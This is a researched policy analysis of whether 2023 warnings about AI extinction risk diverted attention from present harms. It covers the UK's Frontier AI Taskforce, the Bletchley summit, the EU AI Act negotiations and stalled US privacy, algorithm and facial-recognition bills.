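The Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, changed more than any other institution. Ministers announced it in March, and in April the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* set out its first funding and its purpose. Safety was part of its job, but ministers mainly wanted to build "sovereign" British capability and get the models into public services, with the first pilots due within six months. In June, the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named the taskforce's chair and put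 safety research first in describing its work. Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, had warned in the Financial Times in April about a race to "God-like AI".

The taskforce got a new name on 7 September. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, ministers said the name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report the same day. The taskforce's seven advisers were Yoshua Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, three national security officials, the entrepreneur Matt Clifford and a family doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard. None of them specialized in discrimination or worker surveillance.

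Some of the taskforce's partners, including the Center for AI Safety and RAND's Jeff Alstott, were also involved in the American dispute. Another partner, ARC Evals, tested whether models could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Only one partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, had a clear interest in wider social effects. Its founders came to help develop "social evaluations".

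Safety groups had more influence over the taskforce than over any comparable body in Washington. But the taskforce's £100 million had never been meant for work on bias or surveillance. When the taskforce changed direction, the plan to promote AI in public services lost priority, and critics focused on present harms had little reason to miss it.

It's less clear how much of the change safety groups caused. In late May, about a week before the extinction statement, Sunak discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats" with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to a government statement quoted in *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*. Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, pointed out that groups like his had been petitioning the government for years. He doubted they had become any better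 at it, and thought the world had simply got worse.

### What the summit covered

Sunak announced the summit in June, on his first trip to the White House as prime minister. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at that point as in "a state of panic" over the extinction statement. By October Sunak was more measured. Computer Weekly quotes him as saying that existential risk was not something for people "to be losing sleep over right now", but that the summit should deal with it because the consequences would be so serious.

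The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, limited the summit's scope to two kinds of risk from frontier models: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. The organizers said this was "not to minimise" misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, which they thought existing international bodies and national policies could handle best.

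On the first day, four of the eight roundtables were about risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of putting frontier AI into society. The first three were close to catastrophic risk. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarizes all eight discussions, reports that the loss-of-control group concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk", but that there wasn't enough evidence to rule one out for future models. The group also thought that governments might need to restrict or even pause some development.

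The fourth group, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, described the societal risks of known frontier systems as an existential threat to democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. It asked governments to make better use of their existing privacy and liability rules. Participants also discussed present harms in the roundtable on national policy and in the next day's discussions. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. As host, the government had an interest in showing that the meeting had been balanced.

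Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on a joint declaration. Two weeks earlier, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) had reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm"* that Sunak was pressing other governments to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm". The signatories adopted similar wording in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which recognized "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration doesn't use the words "existential" or "extinction".

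An early paragraph of the declaration calls human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and several other issues "critically important". But the signatories' joint agenda covers only frontier risk. Its two items are building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing policies to deal with them. On discrimination, the signatories offered only support for work elsewhere.

### The open letter and the reply to it

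On 30 October, more than 100 organizations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. The coordinators were Connected by Data, a campaign for public control over data; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions; and the Open Rights Group, which works on digital rights. Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the American AFL-CIO also signed.

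The letter makes the diversion charge about as directly as anyone did in 2023. The signatories described the summit as a closed event "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that millions of people were already being harmed when algorithms fired them, lenders judged them by their postcode, or police relied on discredited software to predict crime. They also argued that dealing with these problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

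Their complaint about the guest list was partly right. The published list included no trade unions, and Kate Bell of the TUC called the exclusion "hugely disappointing". But it did include AI Now and Mozilla, as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which work on rights and accountability. The Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy were also on the list. Safety groups had hardly any seats at Schumer's forums but a substantial share of the much smaller civil-society allocation at Bletchley.

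The organizers defended the summit's narrow scope as a division of labor. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that nobody had yet done in-depth international work "solely on the Frontier", as quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit*. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that officials pointed to existing international talks, such as those among the G7, to justify the focus. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it to an environmental summit, which would sensibly put global warming ahead of the more local problems of habitat loss and air pollution.

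The comparison is only partly convincing. A pathogen designed with AI would cross borders, but so does recruitment software, whose sellers operate in many countries. AlgorithmWatch's objection, that attention brings power and that Britain had used its influence to shape how the world talks about AI, is also hard to answer by pointing to other forums. A G7 working group gets less press coverage than Prime Minister Sunak's interview of Elon Musk on the evening the summit ended.

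One of the other forums did produce a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with more members than the EU, was already negotiating it at the time of the Bletchley summit, and participants there welcomed it. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain signed that day. It leaves countries a lot of freedom in how they deal with private companies, so it would do little by itself for someone turned down for a loan.

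### Harris widens the word

Vice President Kamala Harris gave the most prominent reply to the summit's framing in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November, while the summit was under way. *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) began with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which people often call existential because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity". Harris called these threats profound and said they demanded global action. She then described people for whom AI's effects might also feel existential: an older man whom a faulty algorithm removes from his health plan, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and a young father whom biased facial recognition sends to prison.

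Harris wanted "AI safety" to cover "the full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity down to threats to individuals. A White House official had described this as one of the speech's main goals in a background note published by The American Presidency Project (2023). Her argument is effective against the idea that present harms are minor, but it blurs a real distinction. Losing health insurance can ruin a person's life without threatening humanity, and a government may need different people to work on each problem.

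Harris's speech is also evidence on whether concern about extinction crowded out present harms. A summit devoted mostly to frontier risk gave her an audience for a speech about wrongful imprisonment, which fits the view that alarm about AI helps every cause. She also announced measures for both kinds of risk. The American AI Safety Institute would test models, and draft rules on the government's own use of AI would put into practice much of what she had said about harms to individuals.

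### Whether British work on present harms continued

The organizers' reply depended on a promise that Britain was dealing with bias and automation at home, and some of that work did continue. In October 2023 the government opened a competition worth up to £400,000 for ways to reduce bias in AI systems. In March 2024 it published guidance on using AI responsibly in recruitment, the subject of the white paper's fictional example. It also told central government departments that publishing records of the algorithmic tools they use would no longer be voluntary.

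In February 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office also acted, ordering the leisure company Serco to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. The TUC had complained about this kind of worker surveillance, and the regulator stopped it under data-protection law, which had nothing to do with the summit.

The government never introduced the legal duty. Its response to the white paper consultation, in February 2024, kept the voluntary approach and gave regulators £10 million to improve their expertise in AI, a tenth of the taskforce's initial funding. Ministers gave more thought than before to binding rules for the developers of the most capable models, but they didn't legislate for these before losing office in July.

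The funding gap is the critics' best evidence from Britain. It shows which problem the prime minister cared about most, but not that he took the £100 million from the regulators. There is also some evidence that existing expertise lost standing. In September 2023, as the Frontier AI Taskforce was announcing its advisers, the government closed the outside advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, its own unit for questions such as algorithmic bias. The unit continued under a new name. The two events may have had separate causes, but they left officials with fewer independent experts to consult on discrimination and more on runaway AI.

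The government's other retreats on present harms had simpler explanations than warnings about extinction. A data bill that would have loosened the limits on fully automated decisions went to Parliament on 8 March 2023, two weeks before the date on the pause letter. Ministers wanted to reduce the burden of data-protection rules inherited from the EU. On 29 October, three days before the summit, the policing minister urged forces to double their use of facial recognition to search for suspects in recorded images, because he wanted more arrests.

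### A European law that was already under way

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft combined product-safety law with protection of fundamental rights. It would ban a few uses of AI and classify others as "high-risk", such as software that sorts job applicants, decides who gets credit or helps the police. Companies would have to check their data, keep records and provide for human oversight before selling high-risk systems. The draft did not treat general-purpose models as a separate category.

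General-purpose AI entered the negotiations before the extinction warnings did. Member states worked on it through 2022, and the Council, which represents them, adopted a position that included it on 6 December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both camps in the dispute wanted the Act to cover it. The Future of Life Institute had pressed for this since 2021. In April 2023, Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna and researchers from AI Now were among those who published a policy brief arguing that the Act should not exempt general-purpose systems, because the data and design choices behind them cause harm in every product built on them.

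The warnings had an effect in Brussels. In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament answered the pause letter with their own. They disagreed with the pause letter's more alarmist statements but shared some of its concerns, and they promised rules for very powerful AI. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to Parliament.

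The same Parliament also made the protections against present harms much stronger. On 14 June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, it voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, along with several other new bans. An attempt by the largest center-right group to restore exceptions for the police failed. That vote, at the height of attention to extinction, is hard to reconcile with the claim that this attention was displacing attention to surveillance.

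### What the December deal changed

The final talks ran from 6 to 8 December. The negotiators settled the rules for models first. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, which is close to what Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" coauthors had asked for in March. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order.

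The Act's definition of "systemic risk" is broader than catastrophic risk. It includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights, and the Act's introductory text mentions discrimination and disinformation as well as biological weapons and loss of control. A regulator could use these duties against a chatbot that discriminates against millions of people, but not against a simple tool used by a single landlord.

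The table follows six protections from the Commission's draft to the final law.

| Protection | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Banned, with exceptions | Banned | Banned, with exceptions for a shorter list of crimes |
| Facial recognition on recorded footage | High-risk | Banned, except with a judge's approval for serious crimes | High-risk, usually with official approval |
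| Emotion recognition | Allowed, with some duties | Banned in policing, borders, work and education | Banned in work and education |
| Collecting face images in bulk from the internet | No rule | Banned | Banned |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | High-risk | Banned | Banned if based only on profiling |
| Assessing effects on fundamental rights before use | No rule | Required for high-risk systems | Required mainly of public bodies, and for some banking and insurance uses |

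The final law protects people from present harms better than the 2021 draft in every row of the table, but it is weaker than Parliament's version in five of the six. Amnesty International condemned its exceptions for facial recognition.

Those five losses count as diversion only if Parliament accepted them in return for the duties on models. This is possible, because the negotiators agreed on the model rules first, and Parliament's team then spent most of the remaining time on police powers. It could make only so many demands, and may have felt it had already used some of them on the model rules.

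The governments' own wishes explain the outcome at least as well. The Council had already asked for wider police exceptions and a national security exemption in December 2022, months before the pause letter. France, which was preparing for the 2024 Olympics and had just authorized experiments with AI-assisted video surveillance, was especially firm. These governments would have fought Parliament's bans anyway. Showing that a trade took place would require a negotiator's account or a document that made one concession conditional on the other.

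Companies played a larger part in a different loss. The final law lets a firm exempt a product on the high-risk list from the high-risk rules if, for example, the product only does a narrow procedural task. Businesses had lobbied hard for such an exemption, and the Council had included one in 2022. The negotiators did limit the exemption, so a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

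The fight over models also conflicts with the idea that industry prefers rules about the future. In November, France, Germany and Italy nearly broke up the talks by insisting that the developers of these models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which both built such models, had lobbied their governments. Mistral argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI and leave the underlying models alone, so a company trying to avoid obligations was making a present-harms argument.

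The dispute over models certainly occupied ministers and negotiators for much of November, while the articles on surveillance were still open. As a result, people who had slept very little had to settle those articles. If the extinction warnings made the model rules more contentious, they contributed to the delay. But governments that wanted weaker rules on models caused most of it, not people who wanted stronger ones.

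### Why Britain and the EU came out differently

The Bletchley summit had two days and roughly 150 participants, and one government set the agenda. Each roundtable on loss of control took a slot that could have gone to workplace surveillance. The AI Act, by contrast, had room for more articles, and the existing ones had defenders in the members of Parliament who had voted for them, the committees responsible for them, and the civil-society groups that had followed the text for two years. A new concern could take time from other issues in the last few days of negotiation, but it could not easily displace provisions already in the text.

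Two cases can't establish a general rule, and these differ in other ways. Britain had a government that wanted light regulation and a prime minister looking for a role in the world after Brexit, so present harms might have received little attention there even without any talk of extinction. But the difference in legal footing has continued to matter. At Bletchley, the British government said that its new AI Safety Institute, the successor to the taskforce, would look at social harms such as bias as well as loss of control. In February 2025 a different government, without needing a vote, renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would no longer focus on bias.

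The European rules on high-risk AI have also come under pressure, mainly from companies worried about cost and from delays in writing technical standards. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the high-risk rules were due, and that November the Commission proposed postponing those rules to as late as December 2027. A critic can fairly say that protections against the newer concern came first. But to delay the high-risk rules, the Commission had to propose an amending law and take it through Parliament and the Council, where supporters of the rules could publicly oppose it.

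## Why privacy, algorithm and facial-recognition bills stalled

When the extinction warnings came in the spring of 2023, the European Parliament was already well into a law on AI. Congress was not, but it had three well-known proposals on present harms, all older than ChatGPT: a national privacy law, a bill to make companies check their algorithms for bias, and a moratorium on federal use of facial recognition. None has passed. Comparing their progress before and after the warnings can help in judging whether they would have fared better without them.

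### The privacy bill of 2022

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) came closest to passing. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced it in June 2022 with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's senior Republican. The committee approved it 53 to 2 on 20 July.

The ADPPA covered much of what the present-harms critics wanted from an AI law. According to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), the bill would have let companies collect only the data they reasonably needed to provide a service or for one of 17 permitted purposes. It would have barred most companies from using personal data to discriminate by race, gender or other protected traits. It would also have required the largest data holders to assess their algorithms for potential harms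 and send the results to the FTC.

Earlier privacy bills had stalled over whether a federal law should override state laws (preemption) and whether individuals should be able to sue companies that break it (a private right of action). IAPP's *Bipartisan consensus in U.S. federal privacy lawmaking* (2023) counts seven bills since January 2021 that would have overridden stronger state laws, five of them with only Republican sponsors. Of 28 bills with a right to sue, nearly all had only Democratic sponsors. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act was the only bill with both provisions. It would have overridden most state privacy laws and allowed individuals to sue starting two years after it became law.

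The House committee approved that compromise, but Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said the bill had "major enforcement holes". The day after the vote, The Spokesman-Review's *McMorris Rodgers, House Democrats back compromise to pass historic privacy bill* predicted that the bill would not advance unless Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers, who came from the same state, could agree. California's attorney general and nine others objected that it would put a "ceiling" on privacy rights. The only two votes against the bill in committee came from California Democrats (Hendrix, 2022, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act clears committee*).

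On 1 September, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a Californian, opposed the bill as written. She cited Governor Gavin Newsom's view that it did not guarantee the same protections as California's law, according to Axios' *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022). She never brought it to the floor. The advertising industry also opposed the bill, and the head of one trade group said it would "destroy our industry", according to MediaPost's *Senate urged to tackle AI privacy threats*.

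The ADPPA died when that Congress ended in January 2023. All of these obstacles had appeared by September 2022, almost three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost seven before the pause letter became public. Extinction advocacy therefore can't explain the bill's defeat and could only have hurt the second attempt.

### The second attempt

Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, and McMorris Rodgers became the committee's chair. She wanted to revive the bill, but Cantwell was still withholding her support, partly because of trial lawyers' objections, according to R Street Institute's *Update on Comprehensive Data Privacy and Security Legislation*. Roger Wicker, a Republican who had worked on privacy for more than three years, had also left the Senate Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz replaced him as its senior Republican and did not take up the subject.

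A House subcommittee held a privacy hearing on 1 March, according to the law firm Orrick (2023). It held another on 27 April, a month after the pause letter became public. Bryant, in *House subcommittee hearing reiterates need for federal privacy legislation*, counted the April hearing as the 36th in Congress on privacy and data security in five years. So privacy hearings continued after the pause letter, and the 36 hearings had not produced a law.

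Meanwhile, McMorris Rodgers was rewriting the bill. By June she was reportedly weakening the right to sue to make the bill friendlier to business. This probably made it less acceptable to Cantwell, who already thought the 2022 version was too weak. That summer, Fazlioglu (2023) wrote in *U.S. privacy legislation in 2023* that there was little sign the ADPPA would return soon. Fazlioglu listed AI among the subjects complicating the privacy debate, along with surveillance reform, new state laws, children's privacy and reproductive health data.

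Members spent much of the committee's first AI hearing of the year, on 18 October, arguing for a privacy law, which suggests that AI was not pushing privacy aside there. Pallone called privacy legislation "the bedrock of any AI regulation", according to IAPP's *US House subcommittee hearing dives into privacy, AI legislative recommendations* (2023). Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's executive director, agreed in written testimony, urging the committee to put data privacy first and recommending the ADPPA's limits on data collection (Kak, 2023). A vote on a new Speaker interrupted the hearing. House Republicans had removed the previous Speaker with Democratic votes two weeks earlier, and IAPP reported that the leadership fight and a dispute over government funding had slowed the House since August.

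In April 2024, McMorris Rodgers and Cantwell agreed on a draft, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). It would have let people sue as soon as it took effect, which met one of Cantwell's objections to the ADPPA, according to The Hill's *5 things to know about the bipartisan data privacy bill*. The draft also differed from the ADPPA in its rules on opting out of algorithmic decisions (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A subcommittee approved it in May.

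On 20 June the committee released a new version of the draft without the civil-rights section or the right to opt out of important algorithmic decisions. Members introduced it as a bill on 25 June, according to Hunton's *House committee postpones markup amid new privacy bill updates* (2024). Two days later, as the full committee was about to debate and vote on it, staff canceled the session.

Reports differ on the main reason the American Privacy Rights Act markup was canceled. TechTarget's *Data privacy legislation delayed as backlash grows* (2024) attributes the cancellation to more than 50 civil-liberties groups that wanted deleted protections restored. Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* attributes it to Republican opposition to the right to sue. According to IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*, Speaker Mike Johnson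 and Majority Leader Steve Scalise had met the committee's Republicans without McMorris Rodgers the night before, and Scalise had criticized the bill. CyberScoop mentions opposition from civil-liberties groups, Republicans and industry. The Republican leaders' objections were probably decisive, because the leaders controlled which bills reached the House floor.

Present-harms advocates lost ground when drafters cut protections against discriminatory algorithms from the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). The cuts are weak evidence of diversion, because they moved the bill toward Republican positions and did not replace the protections with provisions on catastrophic risk. In *APRA markup cancelation is an opportunity to get privacy right* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for better language on preemption and private lawsuits, two issues that had divided Congress before ChatGPT was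 released.

Preemption has become harder to settle. Five states had comprehensive privacy laws when the House committee approved the ADPPA. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025) counts 19. Each new state law gives companies more reason to want a single national standard, but it also gives that state's congressional delegation a law to defend.

### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

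Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, both Democrats, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019. According to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Policymakers’ Recent Actions Seek to Regulate AI*, the bill would have let the FTC require companies to look for unfair bias in their algorithms and address it. The sponsors reintroduced it in 2022, but neither version got out of committee.

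Wyden, Booker and Clarke introduced a third version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act on 21 September 2023, nearly four months after the extinction statement. Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a bill to regulate AI used in decisions about housing, credit and education, including the new generative systems. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee that day. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) shows no further action in the Senate.

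The record contains no explanation of why it stalled, but the bill had obvious weaknesses. All 12 senators listed as sponsors were Democrats, and Republicans controlled the House. Companies also disputed how the assessments should work. At the October hearing, Victoria Espinel of BSA, a software trade group, accepted assessments of high-risk systems but not a requirement for outside auditors. Kak worried that companies would be "grading their own homework".

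The act's best chance of becoming law was probably as part of a privacy bill. Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat who sponsored the ADPPA with others, said at the same hearing that it had incorporated many of the act's provisions. If so, Pelosi's decision stopped much of the act in 2022, and in June 2024 the APRA's drafters again removed the chance of passing it through a privacy bill.

As with Markey's bills, some of the act's sponsors were interested in both kinds of risk. They included Martin Heinrich, who hosted the forums with Schumer, and Tammy Baldwin, who attended the forum on doomsday scenarios.

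The events of 2023 could also have hurt the act less directly, by leading its supporters to wait for a broader AI package that never came. In its article, Gibson Dunn thought the act might become part of Schumer's AI framework, or move by itself if the framework lost momentum. Waiting would have been a real loss, though one caused mostly by Schumer's decision to start over on AI.

### The facial-recognition moratorium

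Senator Ed Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal have led the effort to halt federal use of facial recognition. Their first bill, in 2020, did not pass. They reintroduced it in 2021, as Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium* reported, and again on 7 March 2023, three weeks before the pause letter became public.

The *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) would have prohibited federal agencies from using biometric surveillance unless Congress explicitly authorized it. State and local governments that used it would have lost certain federal public-safety grants. In *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023), the sponsors stressed the harm these technologies do to marginalized communities. The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and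 *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* (LegiScan, 2023) lists no later action.

Of the three bills, this one's timing best fits the diversion charge, because its sponsors had just reintroduced it when public attention turned to runaway AI. But the two earlier versions had got no further, and Democrats controlled both chambers for most of the life of the second. The third had no Republican among its original sponsors and would have had to pass a Republican-controlled House. A committee chair can also kill a bill by never scheduling it, without giving a reason, so the bill's failure is compatible with almost any explanation.

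| Proposal | Furthest stage before the pause letter | Furthest stage after it | Known obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| National privacy law | Full House committee, July 2022 | House subcommittee, May 2024 | Preemption, private lawsuits, Cantwell, Pelosi, later Scalise and Johnson |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Sent to committee, 2019 and 2022 | Sent to committee, September 2023 | No Republican sponsors in the Senate, disputes over auditing, dependence on the privacy law |
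| Facial-recognition moratorium | Sent to committee, 2020, 2021 and March 2023 | No further action | No Republicans among the original sponsors in 2023 |

### Accounts from people close to the process

The failure of a bill that was already blocked isn't evidence that extinction-risk advocacy diverted policy from present harms, because the bill would have failed anyway. Better evidence would come from people who saw how legislators and their staff divided their time.

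The closest account of this kind comes from Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a former Commerce Department general counsel who has worked on privacy legislation for years. In *Is there hope for privacy legislation in this Congress?* (2024), he wrote that after the ADPPA died, "congressional attention has turned to" AI and children's data. He linked this to the surge of public interest in ChatGPT "and existential questions about AI". Lenhart had similarly described privacy bills as struggling for attention in 2023.

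Kerry's account supports the view that AI in general took attention from privacy. It gives much less support to the charge against safety groups, since existential questions are only part of one of his two explanations, and he also blames Pelosi, California and the changes on the committees. He was writing on 27 March 2024 and saw no comprehensive bill coming, but McMorris Rodgers and Cantwell released one the next month. If an experienced observer missed their negotiations, privacy may have been getting more attention than was publicly visible.

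In an opinion article for The Hill, Laleh Ispahani of Open Society wrote that worries about novel AI issues "shouldn't derail nearly-completed work" on privacy (Ispahani, 2023). She was warning about what might happen, and she also thought the rush to regulate AI was a perfect opportunity to finish that work. Kerry found that 17 House members, three senators and Sam Altman had also recommended a privacy law as a way to deal with AI or related problems. R Street Institute's *R Street panelists say enacting a federal privacy law is key piece* quotes one of the think tank's own experts saying that generative AI had "elevated" the issue.

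Two congressional staff members told TIME that they were meeting roughly as many lobbyists as before, but that AI came up much more often. Most of the lobbyists worked for companies. This is good evidence that AI took time from other subjects, but not that privacy was one of them or that the new conversations were about extinction.

McMorris Rodgers and Cantwell seem to have been far apart on enforcement until late 2023, which is a simpler explanation than distraction by AI for their delay in agreeing on the bill. Critics could argue that the delay was enough to stop the bill, because without that distraction the two chairs might have agreed in the summer of 2023, with well over a year left to pass it. But Scalise was already majority leader then, and nothing suggests that he would have liked a right to sue any better.

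### Company lobbying

The number of organizations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, and 334 of the 451 had not lobbied on it the year before. *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) cites these figures from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics.

The consumer group Public Citizen counted even more clients in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, with the number rising from 272 to 566. Much of the difference is probably due to method, since Public Citizen includes related topics such as self-driving cars and facial recognition, while OpenSecrets searches disclosure forms for "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

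Public Citizen's headline figure of more than 3,400 lobbyists includes each person once per client, so someone who works for both Apple and Oracle appears twice. There were 2,136 individual lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 85% of the larger figure, led by the Chamber of Commerce with 81 lobbyists, Intuit with 64 and Microsoft with 60. Only five of the 50 clients with the most lobbyists did not represent corporate interests: two hospitals, the AFL-CIO, the retirees' group AARP and the National Fair Housing Alliance. No safety group was in the top 50, but two organizations with a direct interest in present harms were.

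Nobody knows how much these organizations spent lobbying on AI. OpenSecrets' total of $957 million for 2023 covers all their lobbying, including a bank's work on taxes and a carmaker's on trade.

Companies had the resources and a reason to block the three proposals. *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, a 2024 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's campaign a success because no bill to regulate AI had advanced. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said the campaign's "constant theme" was that America should not copy the EU.

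The lobbying surge came a year after the ADPPA failed in 2022, so it can't explain that failure. Lobbying also grew partly because Congress's interest in AI made legislation more likely. The case for blaming industry is strongest on the details of the privacy bills, where business groups had spent years opposing private lawsuits and got much of what they wanted in the drafts.

Safety groups were lobbying too. In the same report, Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said that offering to answer technical questions without asking for a vote on any bill was "incredibly powerful". That resembles the influence critics saw in the Horizon fellowships. But Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute compared academics' efforts to be heard over the industry to explaining something to someone "in the front row of a heavy metal concert".

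### China and the privacy laws that did pass

Fear of China helped Congress pass two technology bills within weeks, after years of failing to pass others. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 for a bill to force TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to American platforms. The House then voted unanimously to stop data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries. Both measures became law that April.

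Rivalry with China got Congress to act on privacy, but only where China was involved. The data-broker law bars brokers from selling a person's location history to a company that China controls, but not to an American landlord. Kerry pointed out that China could still get such data through front companies or hacking, and that a comprehensive law like the ADPPA would have protected people better.

At the October 2023 hearing, Indiana Republican Larry Bucshon used the rivalry to argue for broader rules, saying that a national privacy law would help American innovators keep their edge over foreign competitors. According to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), debates about AI, national security and infrastructure later overshadowed the old fights over privacy and social media. The White House's wish to see American AI companies succeed had also largely displaced talk of regulating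 frontier models, so the safety groups' issue lost attention along with the critics'.

### Congress's usual record

Congress rarely passes broad technology laws on any subject. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced his Data Care Act in four consecutive Congresses, most recently with 19 cosponsors. Two House Democrats introduced their Online Privacy Act in 2019, 2021 and 2023. Even the Kids Online Safety Act never got a vote in the House, though it had more than 60 Senate cosponsors by February 2024 and passed the Senate 91 to 3 that July as part of a larger bill.

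The safety groups did no better in the Congress of 2023 and 2024. Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework never became a bill, and Markey's bills on biological threats stopped in committee. If extinction advocacy had captured Congress, one would expect at least one binding rule for frontier models. The general difficulty of passing technology laws therefore explains all of these failures better than competition between the two camps does. The diversion charge could still be true, because a campaign can use up lawmakers' time without winning anything.

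### Work that may never have started

Bill histories don't include proposals that were never written. For example, a staff lawyer may have put off drafting limits on police use of facial recognition because they spent the summer of 2023 learning about model licensing.

If work on advanced AI took time away from privacy legislation, Richard Blumenthal's office is probably the best place to find evidence of it. In early 2022, according to Kerry, Blumenthal and the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn privately agreed on a privacy bill that included important civil-rights language. They never published it, but it helped break the deadlock on privacy and start the negotiations that led to the ADPPA. In 2023, Blumenthal spent much of his time on advanced AI. He held the hearing on catastrophic risk, wrote the licensing framework with Hawley and had an AI fellow in his office.

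Blumenthal was also working on the Kids Online Safety Act with Blackburn, so extinction risk was not the only issue competing for his time. The main obstacles to a privacy law that year were Cantwell and the House Republicans, and he might not have been able to persuade them. His calendars, or an interview with the staff who handled both subjects, could show whether he gave up work on privacy to work on licensing.

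## Experiments, surveys and measures of public attention

There seems to be no public record of how Blumenthal's office, or any other in Congress, divided its time in 2023. Researchers have instead studied evidence that is easier to collect. They have shown headlines to volunteers, tracked Google searches, sorted newspaper opinion articles, surveyed local officials and read the reports of state AI committees.

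### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the diversion charge with 10,800 people. The two political scientists, at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced by gender and political views.

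Each participant joined one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate dangers, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in how they were written.

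Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated what AI was capable of causing, from 1 to 5. Hoes and Gilardi later realized that this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In May the researchers asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, each from 1 to 10. In June they used all three measures.

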